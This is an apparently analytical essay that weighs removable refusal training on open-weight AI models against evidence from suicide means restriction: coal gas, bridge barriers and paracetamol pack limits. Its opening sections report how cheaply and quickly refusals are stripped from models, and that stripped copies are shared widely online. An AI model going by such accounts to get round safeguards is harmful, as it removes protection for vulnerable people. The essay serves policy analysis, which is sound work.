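# What suicide barriers, pack limits and car locks show about removable safeguards on open-weight AI models

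## Removable refusals and the case for weak barriers

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter. ChatGPT and Claude are closed because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights on computers they control, and the public can only send in questions. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put the weights of its flagship model online in early November 2026. Advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

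Developers of both open-weight and closed models usually train them to refuse requests the developer judges harmful, such as help planning a shooting. This refusal training is imperfect in both kinds of model. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR published by Michigan Public, notes that some harmful requests get through while users complain of refusals to innocent ones. But the developer of a closed model has other defences. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions content filters and control over every point of access. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can switch the filters off, and the developer cannot see what anyone asks. Refusal training is part of the downloaded model, so it is often the main obstacle left.

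A stripped model is a copy of an open-weight model whose refusal training someone has removed. The Financial Times stripped a Meta model in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough to do it.

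Removing a model's refusals has never cost much. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is one of the biggest models and does not fit on a laptop, but Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* estimates that the work would take only a few hundred dollars and basic expertise in machine learning. The skill required has fallen sharply. Schwartz says the work was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab. Many people can now skip it by using a model that someone else has already stripped of its refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the main website for sharing AI models held more than 6,500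 models tagged as stripped.

In computer security, a lock that anyone can remove in ten minutes doesn't count as protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies roughly that standard to models whose weights are public. It considers a safeguard robust only if it survives deliberate tampering, and refusal training does not. Researchers who study suicide and crime have long instead compared the number of deaths or thefts in a population with and without a barrier. Some barriers that a determined person can defeat do well by this measure.

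### Situational crime prevention

Situational crime prevention means reducing crime by changing the immediate setting, rather than the offender's character or upbringing, so that offending is harder, riskier, less rewarding or harder to excuse. Ronald Clarke, who headed the research unit of the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, was its main developer. A 1976 Home Office study, *Crime as Opportunity*, had already suggested the idea. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) contrasted it with the conventional view that physical measures merely suppress an impulse to offend, which comes out later and perhaps in a worse form, so effort should go into communities and jobs instead. The same objection applies to refusal training, since people whom one model turns away may simply ask another.

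The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026) describes how Clarke's approach became central to British policy in the 1980s, after crime had risen and confidence in rehabilitation had fallen. It also treats better home and vehicle security as the likely cause of the sharp international falls in burglary and vehicle crime since the mid-1990s.

The theory rests on an assumption about choice that Clarke and a fellow criminologist, Derek Cornish, deliberately kept minimal. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* describes it as a very weak version of rational choice. It assumes that offenders act for a purpose, take some account of effort, risk and reward, and could have done otherwise. They need not weigh every option in advance or care mainly about money. If people also differ in how much they want what a crime would bring, then making it harder, riskier or less rewarding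 will put somebody off.

Suppose a person goes ahead with an act when the benefit they expect, *b*, is greater than the effort and risk involved, *c*. A barrier that adds *d* to the effort and risk stops only the people whose *b* lies between *c* and *c* + *d*. The number of acts prevented is the number of people in that range. A small *d* can therefore prevent many acts if many people have a *b* just above *c*, while even a large *d* can prevent very few if hardly anyone is in the range.

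People inside the band are casual actors, who give up at a small obstacle, and people above it are skilled actors, who are able and willing to overcome one. Ability matters as well as desire, because a practised person needs less effort to overcome the same obstacle. The arithmetic doesn't determine how much harm each group does.

Clarke's early lists grouped techniques under three headings: increase the effort, increase the risk and reduce the reward. By 2003 Cornish and Clarke had five families of five techniques each. Steering locks and entry phones raise the effort of a theft. Street lighting and burglar alarms raise the risk of getting caught. Tags that spill ink on a stolen garment reduce the reward. The fourth family reduces provocation, for instance by keeping rival football fans apart or running a fair taxi queue late at night. The fifth removes excuses, for instance with roadside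 displays that show drivers their speed.

Offenders' perceptions matter a good deal. Clarke's 1983 definition, which Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* reproduces, already included risks "as perceived by a wide range of offenders", and in 1997 Clarke rewrote the headings to refer to perceived effort, perceived risk and anticipated reward. In one study described in the textbook chapter, police in three South Wales villages used door-to-door calls and a lot of publicity to persuade householders to mark their property, and burglary fell. The researcher, Gloria Laycock, credited the publicity. The real risk to burglars had not gone up, but local burglars believed that it had. A barrier of this kind works for as long as people overrate it. A refusal may well stop someone who has never heard of models with their refusals stripped out, but it will lose some of that effect as more people learn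 about them.

The rational-choice framing assumes little, but not everyone accepts it. Richard Wortley and Nick Tilley have proposed ten tenets to replace it, which the Police Foundation reprints. Two of them apply to weak barriers. One is that people are only partly aware of how a situation affects them, so an obstacle can work without anyone doing a calculation. The other is that the same person's potential to commit a crime varies over time. Someone who would have pushed past the barrier on Friday night may not want to on Saturday morning, so *b* in the notation above changes over time.

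### Means restriction

Means restriction is the practice of making a method of suicide less available or less lethal across a population. It is based on the idea that access to a method affects whether people die, not only how. In Britain, the total number of suicides fell substantially when non-toxic gas replaced the toxic gas in household pipes, although other methods remained. If every suicidal person had been set on dying and ready to use another method, the switch would have changed the recorded causes of death but not the total.

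Criminologists took up that case early. It appears in *Crime as Opportunity*, and in 1988 Clarke and Pat Mayhew argued from it that if opportunity matters even for suicide, it should matter for crime, where motives are less deep. The inference is shaky because a barrier's effect depends on how long a motive lasts rather than how deep it is. A suicidal crisis may pass, while a fraudster's shallower desire for money can last for years.

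This research often uses rate ratios and interrupted time series. A rate ratio is the rate of an event with a measure in place divided by the rate without it, so 0.1 means a 90% fall and 1 means no change. An interrupted time series compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after a dated change, such as the day a law takes effect. If a rate was already falling, it would probably have kept falling without the law, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop to the law. An interrupted time series accounts for the earlier trend, but it can still mix the law's effect with the effects of anything else that happened at about the same date.

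### Ways round a barrier

People get round barriers in different ways, and the differences decide which evidence is relevant to AI.

Bypass is defeating a barrier and using the means it guards, as when a child guesses the passcode on a parent's tablet and plays a forbidden game. Substitution is leaving the barrier alone and using a different means to the same end. The child might play on an old games console instead. Displacement is moving the same kind of act to another place, time or target. For example, the child might wait for the weekend and play the game at a grandparent's house, where nobody locks the tablet.

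Criminologists often count a change of technique as one more type of displacement. It is better treated separately, because the best-known successful barriers differ in whether people can bypass them. Nobody at home could turn the new household gas back into the old kind, so people could switch to another method but could not bypass the change. Buyers can bypass a legal limit on the size of a painkiller pack by getting more of the same product at another shop.

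The British gas story is therefore good evidence that many people do not switch to another method, but it doesn't show how many would bypass a barrier if they could, because nobody could bypass that one. Refusal training is more like the pack limit, which can be bypassed. As a precedent for a removable safeguard, household gas answers only the easier half of the question.

Someone refused by an open-weight model can take any of the three routes. Bypass is removing the model's refusals, or downloading a copy from which someone else has removed them. Substitution is using a search engine or a library instead. Displacement is taking the same request to another model that refuses less.

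A measure sometimes reduces harm beyond the places or targets it protects, an effect called diffusion of benefits. When the University of Surrey installed cameras covering three car parks, crime fell in those three and in a fourth nearby that the cameras did not cover. The most likely reason is again perception, because thieves do not know exactly where a measure stops.

### The argument by analogy

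The security writer Daniel Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, applied this way of thinking to AI in July. Miessler observes that handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, yet grocery stores do not put them in the convenience aisle, because people want "friction between people having negative, impulsive thoughts and them actually taking those actions". Miessler argues that popular chatbots and popular open models should, for the same reason, refuse a request for help with self-harm or violence and ask the person what is going on. Miessler concedes that models without such limits will exist, but thinks they should not be the norm for billions of people. Miessler also wants open models to be as good as or better than anything closed.

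The essay is short and offers no data, and its examples do not all fit its argument. Friction works against impulsive acts. Some of Miessler's examples are impulsive, but planning a terrorist attack and designing a virus are not. Someone willing to spend months on a project can take ten minutes to strip a model's refusals. The shop comparison also makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is. A grocery store and a gun shop are separate places with different rules, whereas original and stripped models are on the same website, where a user can get from one to the other with a single search.

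Still, there is a serious argument here, and it goes better in premises:

1. Some barriers that people can get round cut harm.
2. They do so through identifiable mechanisms.
3. Refusal training on open-weight models engages those mechanisms.
4. So refusal training on open-weight models cuts harm.

Premise 1 can be settled by looking at what happened when particular barriers went up. Premise 2 is harder to establish, since a study can show that deaths fell without showing why. It is still necessary, because without a mechanism we have no basis for applying what happened at a shop counter to a piece of software.

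The argument depends most on premise 3, which can fail if a model has few or no refusals to remove in the area of concern. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. A British and American government assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the safeguards on an earlier Moonshot model did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

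When a model does refuse, the people the barrier is meant to stop still have to encounter it. A pack limit applies to every buyer at every purchase, but refusal training affects only people who use the original model, and one person can remove it in ten minutes and share the modified version with everyone else. The mechanism must also suit the harm, because delay does not help when the motive lasts. Even if premise 3 holds, the conclusion gives only the direction of the effect, since a barrier can work through a real mechanism and still make too little difference to notice.

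UK AISI, a government institute, takes nearly the same position as Miessler on the external filters that some developers release with open-weight models. It writes that users can trivially disable these filters, but that they can still protect against accidental harm and against unsophisticated users. This claim is about filters rather than refusal training, and the institute gives no measurement of how much harm the filters prevent.

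## How delay saves lives: coal gas and bridge barriers

A delay saves a life only if something changes while the person waits. Researchers who study means restriction describe roughly the following sequence. A person in a crisis, when the wish to die is much stronger than usual, has a particular means in mind and meets an obstacle to it. During the delay, the crisis may ease, somebody may step in, or the person may turn to another means and survive. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, list much the same outcomes and add that people often lose heart when their preferred means is not readily available.

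The sequence can fail at any step. If the crisis lasts for months, an hour's delay achieves little. Someone with no strong preference for one method will use another, which may be just as lethal.

Let *g* be the share of all suicides that involve the restricted means, and *k* the share of those deaths that would still happen by some other means if the restricted one were unavailable. Removing the means completely then cuts total suicides by *g*(1 − *k*). If the means accounts for 40% of suicides and a quarter of those deaths would still happen, the total falls by 30%.

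Most of the dispute is about *k*, but *g* also matters. When *g* is small, even a perfect barrier changes the total too little to detect.

### How long a crisis lasts

The best-known evidence that crises pass comes from the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Richard Seiden, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, traced people whom police and others had stopped from jumping there. He reported in 1978 that the large majority had not later died by suicide. *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges* (Merli and Costanza, 2024) describes interviews with people rescued at the same bridge. Most did not want to try again, and some survivors said they would not have considered another place or method.

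This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of time. The people restrained may have been more ambivalent than those who died, since they were there long enough for somebody to reach them. Restraint also leads to a conversation, and often to hospital care and attention from a worried family, none of which a fence provides. A group in which most people survive can still have a far higher risk of suicide than the general population.

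Other researchers have asked survivors how much time passed between deciding and acting, and many survivors answer in minutes. These answers are hard to interpret because survivors are recalling a period of extreme distress, and nobody can interview the people who died. It is also unclear when a decision begins. Someone who has thought about suicide for years may date the decision to the last ten minutes, even though they were in danger for much longer.

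The idea of the impulsive suicide has the same problem. Merli and Costanza rely on it, yet concede that the term lacks a proper definition and that a generally impulsive temperament does not explain such deaths. *Surgical health policy advocacy and suicide prevention* (2026) presents the claim that bridge suicides are more often unplanned as the view of prevention advocates, not as a finding. The long journeys people made to one bridge are some evidence to the contrary, since they take some planning. Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, found that people who died at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne had typically travelled about 15 kilometres from home, compared with 3 for other bridges.

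For delay to save lives, the crisis must be short compared with the time the obstacle adds, but the person need not be acting on impulse. Someone can spend an afternoon planning a suicide and feel differently the next day. Interviews cannot establish how common that is, but death rates can at least show whether *k* is close to 1, as it would be if crises were long and people readily changed methods.

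### Coal gas

The toxic gas piped into British homes was made from coal. During the 1960s and early 1970s, the industry removed the poisonous component and then switched to natural gas. The change reached nearly every household and had nothing to do with suicide policy, so it comes close to an experiment.

In *The coal gas story* (1976), the psychiatrist Norman Kreitman broke down suicide rates for England and Wales and for Scotland from 1960 to 1971 by age and sex. Gas suicides fell markedly in every group, and the timing matched the fall in the gas's toxicity. Kreitman considered whether revised rules for classifying deaths, or a shift between suicide and accident verdicts, could explain the pattern, and concluded that a simple causal explanation was likely.

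*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

Kreitman's paper reports that suicide by other methods generally increased, and markedly so in some groups. Yet people often retell the coal gas case as one with no substitution. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, for example, describes a 30% fall in the national rate without compensatory increases in other methods.

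The estimate of substitution depends on the years chosen. Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* gives Clarke and Mayhew's counts for a longer period. England and Wales had 5,298 suicides in 1958, including 2,637 by gas, and 3,944 in 1977, including eight by gas. Gas deaths therefore fell by 2,629, while deaths by other methods rose by 1,275. If that whole rise were substitution, *k* would be about 0.48, and nearly half of the people whom the new gas spared would have died by another method.

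The results are much better between 1962–63 and 1970–71. In the rates that Lim and colleagues collected, gas suicides fell by 85% and all suicides by a third. Subtracting gas suicides from the total leaves a rise of only about 5% in suicides by other methods, which would put *k* below 0.1. But the same review reports a 28% rise in other methods (a rate ratio of 1.28), because it takes that ratio from a different study.

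Scotland did worse, and the Netherlands worse still.

| | Years compared | Gas share of suicides at start | Gas suicides | All suicides | Rate ratio, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 43% | down 85% | down 33% | 1.28 |
| Scotland | 1962 to 1975 | 46% | down 95% | down 10% | 1.57 |
| Netherlands | 1962 to 1973 | 21% | down 97% | up 31% | 1.66 |

*Rates and rate ratios from Lim and colleagues; the gas shares follow from their rates.*

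The same change did much less in Scotland than in England and Wales because suicides by other methods rose faster in Scotland. The size of *g* doesn't explain the difference, since gas accounted for a slightly larger share of suicides in Scotland. Scots may have switched methods more readily, or suicide in Scotland may have been increasing for unrelated reasons, hiding the benefit.

In a follow-up paper, *Crime as Opportunity* (1989), Clarke and Mayhew compared the three places and favoured the second reading. They argued that a growing tendency to suicide in Scotland and the Netherlands had masked the effect of the safer gas, but admitted that their evidence did not rule out displacement to other methods.

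The Dutch figures give some support to the masking argument. Gas suicides in the Netherlands fell by about 14 per million people, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if every prevented gas death had become a death by another method, that would explain less than half of the rise, so something else was driving Dutch suicides up. In Scotland the rise in other methods was about three quarters the size of the fall in gas deaths, so on the totals alone substitution could account for the whole rise.

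Crombie, in *Suicide in England and Wales and in Scotland*, found that the two British trends diverged because suicide rates among people over 45 fell by different amounts, not because coal gas suicide had been more common in one place or had declined differently there. Male suicide also rose faster in Scotland during the 1970s. The table's comparison is therefore a little unfair to Scotland, because its figures run to 1975 while the English ones stop in 1971.

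One of Lester's own re-analyses found displacement in the Netherlands, while another, with a colleague, found no apparent displacement in Scotland, so they do not settle the matter. Both explanations probably hold to some degree, but no one can say in what proportion.

### Other explanations for the British fall

Some contemporaries credited other causes for the fall in suicide. In "Suicide prevention", a letter to the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, Christopher Bagley attributed the fall largely to factors other than the gas. Bagley, a sociologist at the University of Surrey, had published an evaluation of a suicide prevention scheme in 1968. A 1973 article in *New Society* said the gas may have contributed but also credited the Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers listen to people in distress.

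Kreitman thought that neither the charities nor better psychiatric care could have produced such changes. The pattern supports his view, because there is no reason to expect a helpline to prevent gas suicides in every age group while suicides by other methods go up.

The economy doesn't explain the fall either. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, point out that suicide fell between 1962 and 1971 while unemployment rose, contrary to both earlier British experience and the trend in other developed countries. They also found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and non-gas suicide from 1955 to 1980. If unemployment was pushing up suicide by other methods, less of that rise was substitution, and the true *k* is lower than the raw counts imply. But two series that both climb for 25 years will usually correlate, and Kreitman and Platt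 judged the link complex and probably largely indirect.

*Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, by Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, re-examined England and Wales from 1950 to 1975. It found that overdose deaths partly offset the fall among women and younger men, with no immediate increase in other methods. Some of those people may have switched from gas to medicines. But Lim and colleagues note that psychotropic medicines, many of them fairly toxic at the time, were becoming more common in the same years, as were cars. The extra overdoses may therefore be another case of availability affecting deaths.

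Household gas had also once been a new means of suicide. *Suicide epidemics* covers England and Wales from 1919 to 1935, as gas suicide spread. Among men, the gas suicide rate rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while the rate for all other methods fell by only 0.9. If the men who used gas would otherwise have died by other methods, the two changes should have roughly cancelled out. Instead, about seven eighths of the increase added to the total suicide rate. The Depression may have raised suicide in those years anyway, so the fraction is not exact. But few other explanations would account for total suicides rising as gas suicide spread and falling when the gas became safe.

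Lim and colleagues also tried to estimate substitution across 29 restrictions on gas, pesticides and medicines in many countries. They plotted the change in suicide by the restricted poison against the change in suicide by all other methods. A slope of −1 would mean deaths by other methods rose, on average, by as much as deaths by the poison fell. They found a slope of −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.25 to 0.14, and concluded that the changes in suicide by other methods were coincidental.

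That is probably too strong. The comparison mixes countries and decades and makes no allowance for trends already under way. Suicides by other methods rose after the gas change in eight of the 13 places with usable figures. Only four of the 62 studies in the review were interrupted time series, and all four concerned medicines. The evidence for coal gas, the most famous case, is mostly a comparison of rates before and after the change. In England and Wales, that evidence is very hard to reconcile with full substitution but compatible with partial substitution.

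We also can't use the coal gas evidence to separate two of the ways an obstacle may work. Some people presumably made no attempt because the crisis passed. Others used a method that doctors could treat more easily, which is how New Society's writer explained why non-fatal self-poisoning rose while deaths fell. This second group survived because the alternative was less lethal, with little help from delay.

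### Barriers on bridges

Nobody could bypass the change in household gas. Some bridge barriers are also almost impossible to get past, but others are low or cover only part of the span, and these give some evidence on obstacles that a determined person can defeat.

The effect at the protected site is very large. In 2020, Okolie and colleagues pooled 12 before-and-after studies in *Means restriction to prevent suicide by jumping*, a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. They found a rate ratio of 0.09, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.27. Across the studies, deaths fell from 5.5 a year to 0.8, or about 86%. Cochrane quotes a 91% reduction, but that figure compares total deaths and doesn't allow for the sites being observed for fewer years after the restrictions than before.

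Low or partial barriers were less effective. Merli and Costanza describe a survey of 15 Swiss sites where barriers cut suicides by 69% on average, but only tall, full-length barriers were fully effective. In Norway, deaths stopped at two bridges with full-length barriers but continued at one where the barrier covered only the main section. After a cliff near Sydney got a low fence, cameras, crisis phones and new police procedures, women's deaths fell but men's rose slightly.

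Deaths at the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol fell from 8.2 to 4.0 a year after its main span was fenced in 1998, according to *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox and colleagues, 2013). Bridge staff told researchers that even people who got past the fence sometimes took long enough for someone to reach them. The fence was still useful in those cases because it gave staff time to act, and the delay would have been much less useful without them.

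All of this evidence comes from observational studies. Authorities tend to build barriers after a bad run of deaths, and because a bad run is partly chance, deaths would often have fallen in the following years even without a barrier. Auckland offers a check on this because it also took a barrier down. Grafton Bridge had one death a year while its old screens were in place. After the council removed them in 1996, the rate rose to 3.2 a year, and there were no deaths in the first years after a better barrier went up in 2003. Chance is unlikely to explain both the rise and the fall, though the numbers are small, with five deaths in the first period and 19 in the second. Cox and colleagues also report no change in the number of suicides by jumping across Auckland as a whole.

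The number of reviews in this field makes the evidence look bigger than it is. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews), found 20 reviews covering 179 separate studies of all kinds of means restriction. Ten of the reviews dealt with jumping, but together they drew on only 22 studies. Each of those studies appeared in about four of the ten reviews on average. This is an overlap of 35% on the standard index, where anything above 15% counts as very high.

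Five years before Cochrane's review, *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis and colleagues, 2015) reported the same rate ratio and interval to two decimal places: 0.09, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.27. The results probably match largely because both reviews counted the same few bridges, rather than because one independently replicated the other.

Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality. That label is harsher than the faults behind it, which were usually that the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or had not listed the studies they excluded. Several of the reviews were written before anyone expected registration. Cochrane's review got the top rating for its methods, but Cochrane graded the underlying evidence as low quality because it came from before-and-after studies rather than experiments. All the jumping studies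 come from high-income countries, and the only one that reported men and women separately found a reduction for men but not for women.

### Deaths at other sites

A barrier can reduce suicides at one bridge without saving lives if people jump from another bridge instead. In 2013, Pirkis and colleagues pooled nine studies and found that jumping suicides fell by 86% at protected sites and rose by 44% at nearby sites, but still fell by 28% across the areas as a whole. Steeg and colleagues see the rise as a reason to keep monitoring. Merli and Costanza think it is mostly noise, since the interval around it made a fall at nearby sites almost as likely as a rise.

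Much of that estimate came from Toronto, where a barrier cut deaths at one bridge from nine a year to 0.1. Four years on, researchers found that deaths at other bridges had risen by 63% and that the city's total number of suicides by jumping had not changed. Seven years later, the same researchers found that deaths at the other bridges were 20% below their pre-barrier level and that the city had fewer suicides by jumping overall. They blamed the early rise on media reports about bridge suicides. Washington had a similar rise that lasted a year.

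Later pooled estimates have moved towards no displacement, though some are less reassuring than their summaries suggest. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence combined seven studies and found no significant increase in deaths at other sites. But its rate ratio was 1.46, with an interval from 0.84 to 2.54, which is compatible with anything from a modest fall to more than a doubling, so it doesn't rule out displacement. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* (Bandara and colleagues, 2022) gives a better estimate, based on more data. Its ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.20, which makes a rise like the 44% in the 2013 review unlikely.

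Before the West Gate Bridge got its barrier, completed in 2011, it accounted for about 40% of jumping suicides in the Australian state of Victoria. Afterwards it had none. Dwyer and colleagues counted every such death in the state from 2000 to 2019 and estimated that, after the barrier, the statewide rate was 65% lower than expected. Deaths at other bridges were 69% lower than expected, so the benefit extended beyond the West Gate. The researchers suggest that people in Victoria had strongly associated this kind of suicide with the West Gate, and that once the deaths there stopped, the idea came to mind less often.

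The 65% reduction is relative to the number of deaths expected. At places other than bridges there were 93 deaths in the 110 months before the work and 143 in the 105 months after it. This is not evidence of an increase under the statistical model, which allows for population growth and a steady upward trend over the whole 20 years. If that trend would have levelled off by itself, or was partly displacement, the benefit was smaller than 65%. A cruder measure suggests a smaller gain, with jumping falling from 4.6% to 3.6% of all suicides in Victoria.

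Total suicides in the state did not change detectably, with a rate ratio of 1.01 (interval 0.93 to 1.11). The data cannot show whether everyone found another method, because *g* was far too small. The bridge accounted for about ten of the state's nearly 600 suicides a year, so *g* was under 2%. Even with no substitution, the barrier would have cut the total by less than 2%, well inside that interval. Similarly, jumping suicides in Brisbane fell by a third after a barrier went up, but suicides overall did not change. Bridge studies are good evidence on whether people go to another bridge but provide very little on whether they use another method, for which coal gas remains the better guide.

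### The Golden Gate net

San Francisco argued for decades over whether a suicide barrier on the Golden Gate Bridge would do any good. Workers finished a steel net there in January 2024, at a cost of nearly $225 million. A 2025 press release from BMJ Group, which publishes the journal *Injury Prevention*, summarises the first study of the results. The bridge averaged 2.48 suicides a month from 2000 until work began in 2018. The average fell to 1.83 a month during construction and 0.67 a month in 2024, 73% below the level before construction.

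Deaths halved in the net's second year. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in* reports eight in 2024 and four in 2025. None of the four came after May. SFist's *Two years in, Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention nets* (2026) puts the average before the net at about 30 a year and mentions one reported death in the first weeks of January 2026.

The researchers had only a year of data after completion and could not look for deaths elsewhere. Given what happened in Toronto, the first few years are also a poor guide to displacement in either direction. Despite this limited evidence, two US senators, Alex Padilla and Thom Tillis, introduced a bill in September 2026 to fund barriers at bridges, stations and other structures across the country, and research into which measures work best (Maxwell, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier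 Bill*).

The bridge's records provide rare data on how often someone steps in during the time before a jump. Staff, police and passers-by stopped 8.22 people a month before construction and 11 a month in 2024. Of the people who were either stopped or died, about 77% were stopped before the net and about 94% afterwards. In 2025, with 94 people stopped and four deaths, the share was 96%.

Some of that improvement may come from better training or more patrols, since interventions had already risen to more than 14 a month during construction. It is also hard to tell whether fewer people now go to the bridge intending to die. SFist describes the 94 interventions in 2025 as about half the annual average and suggests that the net may be deterring people. That figure is about half the rate during construction, which was about 173 a year, but close to the earlier rate of about 99. Deaths fell by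 far more than interventions did, which suggests that many people in crisis still reach the bridge and that the net and the people watching over it stop most of them there.

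## Limiting the harm of each act: paracetamol packs and speed bumps

Some measures reduce the damage a harmful act does without preventing it. If *n* is the number of acts and *h* is the average harm per act, total harm is *n* × *h*. A bridge barrier mostly reduces *n*. A smaller pack of paracetamol or a speed bump may leave *n* almost unchanged and still save lives by lowering *h*.

Limiting the harm of each act can work even if nobody changes their mind, so it matters less whether a crisis lasts an hour or a month. But it depends on people using what they already have to hand, such as the packet in the cupboard.

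### The British pack limit

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is a common painkiller that can cause fatal liver damage in overdose. In September 1998 the British government limited how much paracetamol or aspirin a shop could sell in one pack, with a lower limit for supermarkets and other general shops than for pharmacies. According to *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007), the law still let a customer buy several packs at a time, and retailers agreed only voluntarily to stop at the equivalent of one pharmacy pack.

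Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (2004), in *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, concede that the law does not stop someone intent on a large supply from going to several shops. They still expected it to help, because overdoses are often impulsive and people often take what is already at home. The law's main aim was to reduce household stocks.

The early results looked like a fall in *h*. Deaths from paracetamol and aspirin-type drugs dropped by 22% in the year after the law and stayed down for the next two. Large paracetamol overdoses were 20% less common in the second and third years. Hospitals saw 15% fewer paracetamol overdoses in the first year but no reduction after that, so people were soon taking overdoses about as often as before.

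The average pack of paracetamol shrank by about a third, but shops sold more packs, and by 2001–02 the total amount sold was about 12% higher than before the law. Homes may still have held less at any one time. A household that finishes one pack before buying the next has, on average, about half a pack in the cupboard, so smaller packs reduce its stock even if it takes just as many painkillers in a year. A household that buys several small packs at once doesn't get this protection, and sales figures don't show how common each habit was.

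Some people also switched drugs. Overdoses of ibuprofen, which the law did not cover, rose by 27% in the second and third years, with little or no effect on deaths.

### Eleven years of deaths

*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, by Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), is the longest follow-up and uses an interrupted time series. They counted deaths in England and Wales in each quarter from 1993 to 2009 in which paracetamol was the only drug and the coroner recorded either suicide or an open verdict, which means the person's intent was unclear. They fitted a line to the 23 quarters before the law, extended it to the end of 2009, and compared it with the actual number of deaths.

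There were about 17 fewer deaths a quarter (interval 9 to 25) than expected from extending the earlier trend. This was a 43% reduction, or 765 fewer deaths over 11 and a quarter years. Including accidental poisonings, the reduction was 990 deaths.

The researchers calculated the 43% fall by assuming that deaths, which had been rising before the law, would have kept rising for another decade. They also made a more cautious calculation, assuming that deaths would have stayed at their 1998 level. The fall was then 35% in the journal article and 36% in the team's longer report, Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, and the number of deaths avoided was roughly 550 instead of 765.

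The results for liver transplants are weaker. Registrations for a transplant after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61% relative to the earlier trend, but the fall was not statistically significant under the cautious method. Actual transplants fell by about three a quarter, with an interval from a fall of 12 to a rise of six. People often misreport the 61%. The summary of the team's longer report describes it as a fall in transplants, and *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a study of Scottish hospital data, applies it to deaths as well.

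In Oxford, where researchers record every case of self-harm that reaches the hospital, non-fatal paracetamol overdoses averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 a year afterwards. These figures come from only one hospital, but they are what we would expect if the law lowered *h* and left *n* unchanged. They also make it hard to attribute the fall in deaths to a fall in overdoses.

Better hospital treatment would also lower *h*. Hawton and colleagues reply that treatment improved gradually, whereas deaths dropped abruptly when the law took effect. But the abrupt drop depends on the date chosen for the break in the trend. Manufacturers had begun changing their packs about nine months before the law took effect. When the researchers moved the break back to January 1998, deaths still fell significantly over the period, but the abrupt drop disappeared.

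### Which deaths to compare

Morgan and colleagues looked at much the same deaths up to 2004 and found little evidence that the law had an effect. They agreed that paracetamol deaths had fallen, from a peak of 8.8 per million people in 1997 to 5.3 in 2004, with a significant step down at the time of the law. But deaths involving aspirin, antidepressants and compound painkillers (paracetamol combined with another drug) had also risen until 1997 and then declined. If poisoning deaths of all kinds were falling, paracetamol deaths might have fallen without the new packs.

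To test this, they divided the death rate for each comparison group by the rate for paracetamol, year by year. If the law had cut paracetamol deaths and nothing else, these ratios should have jumped in 1999. The aspirin ratio hardly moved, and the change in the antidepressant ratio was small enough to be chance, but the ratios for compound painkillers and for suicides that did not involve drugs jumped. Paracetamol deaths fell more sharply at the time of the law than deaths in two of the four comparison groups, which is a more mixed result than the paper's conclusion suggests.

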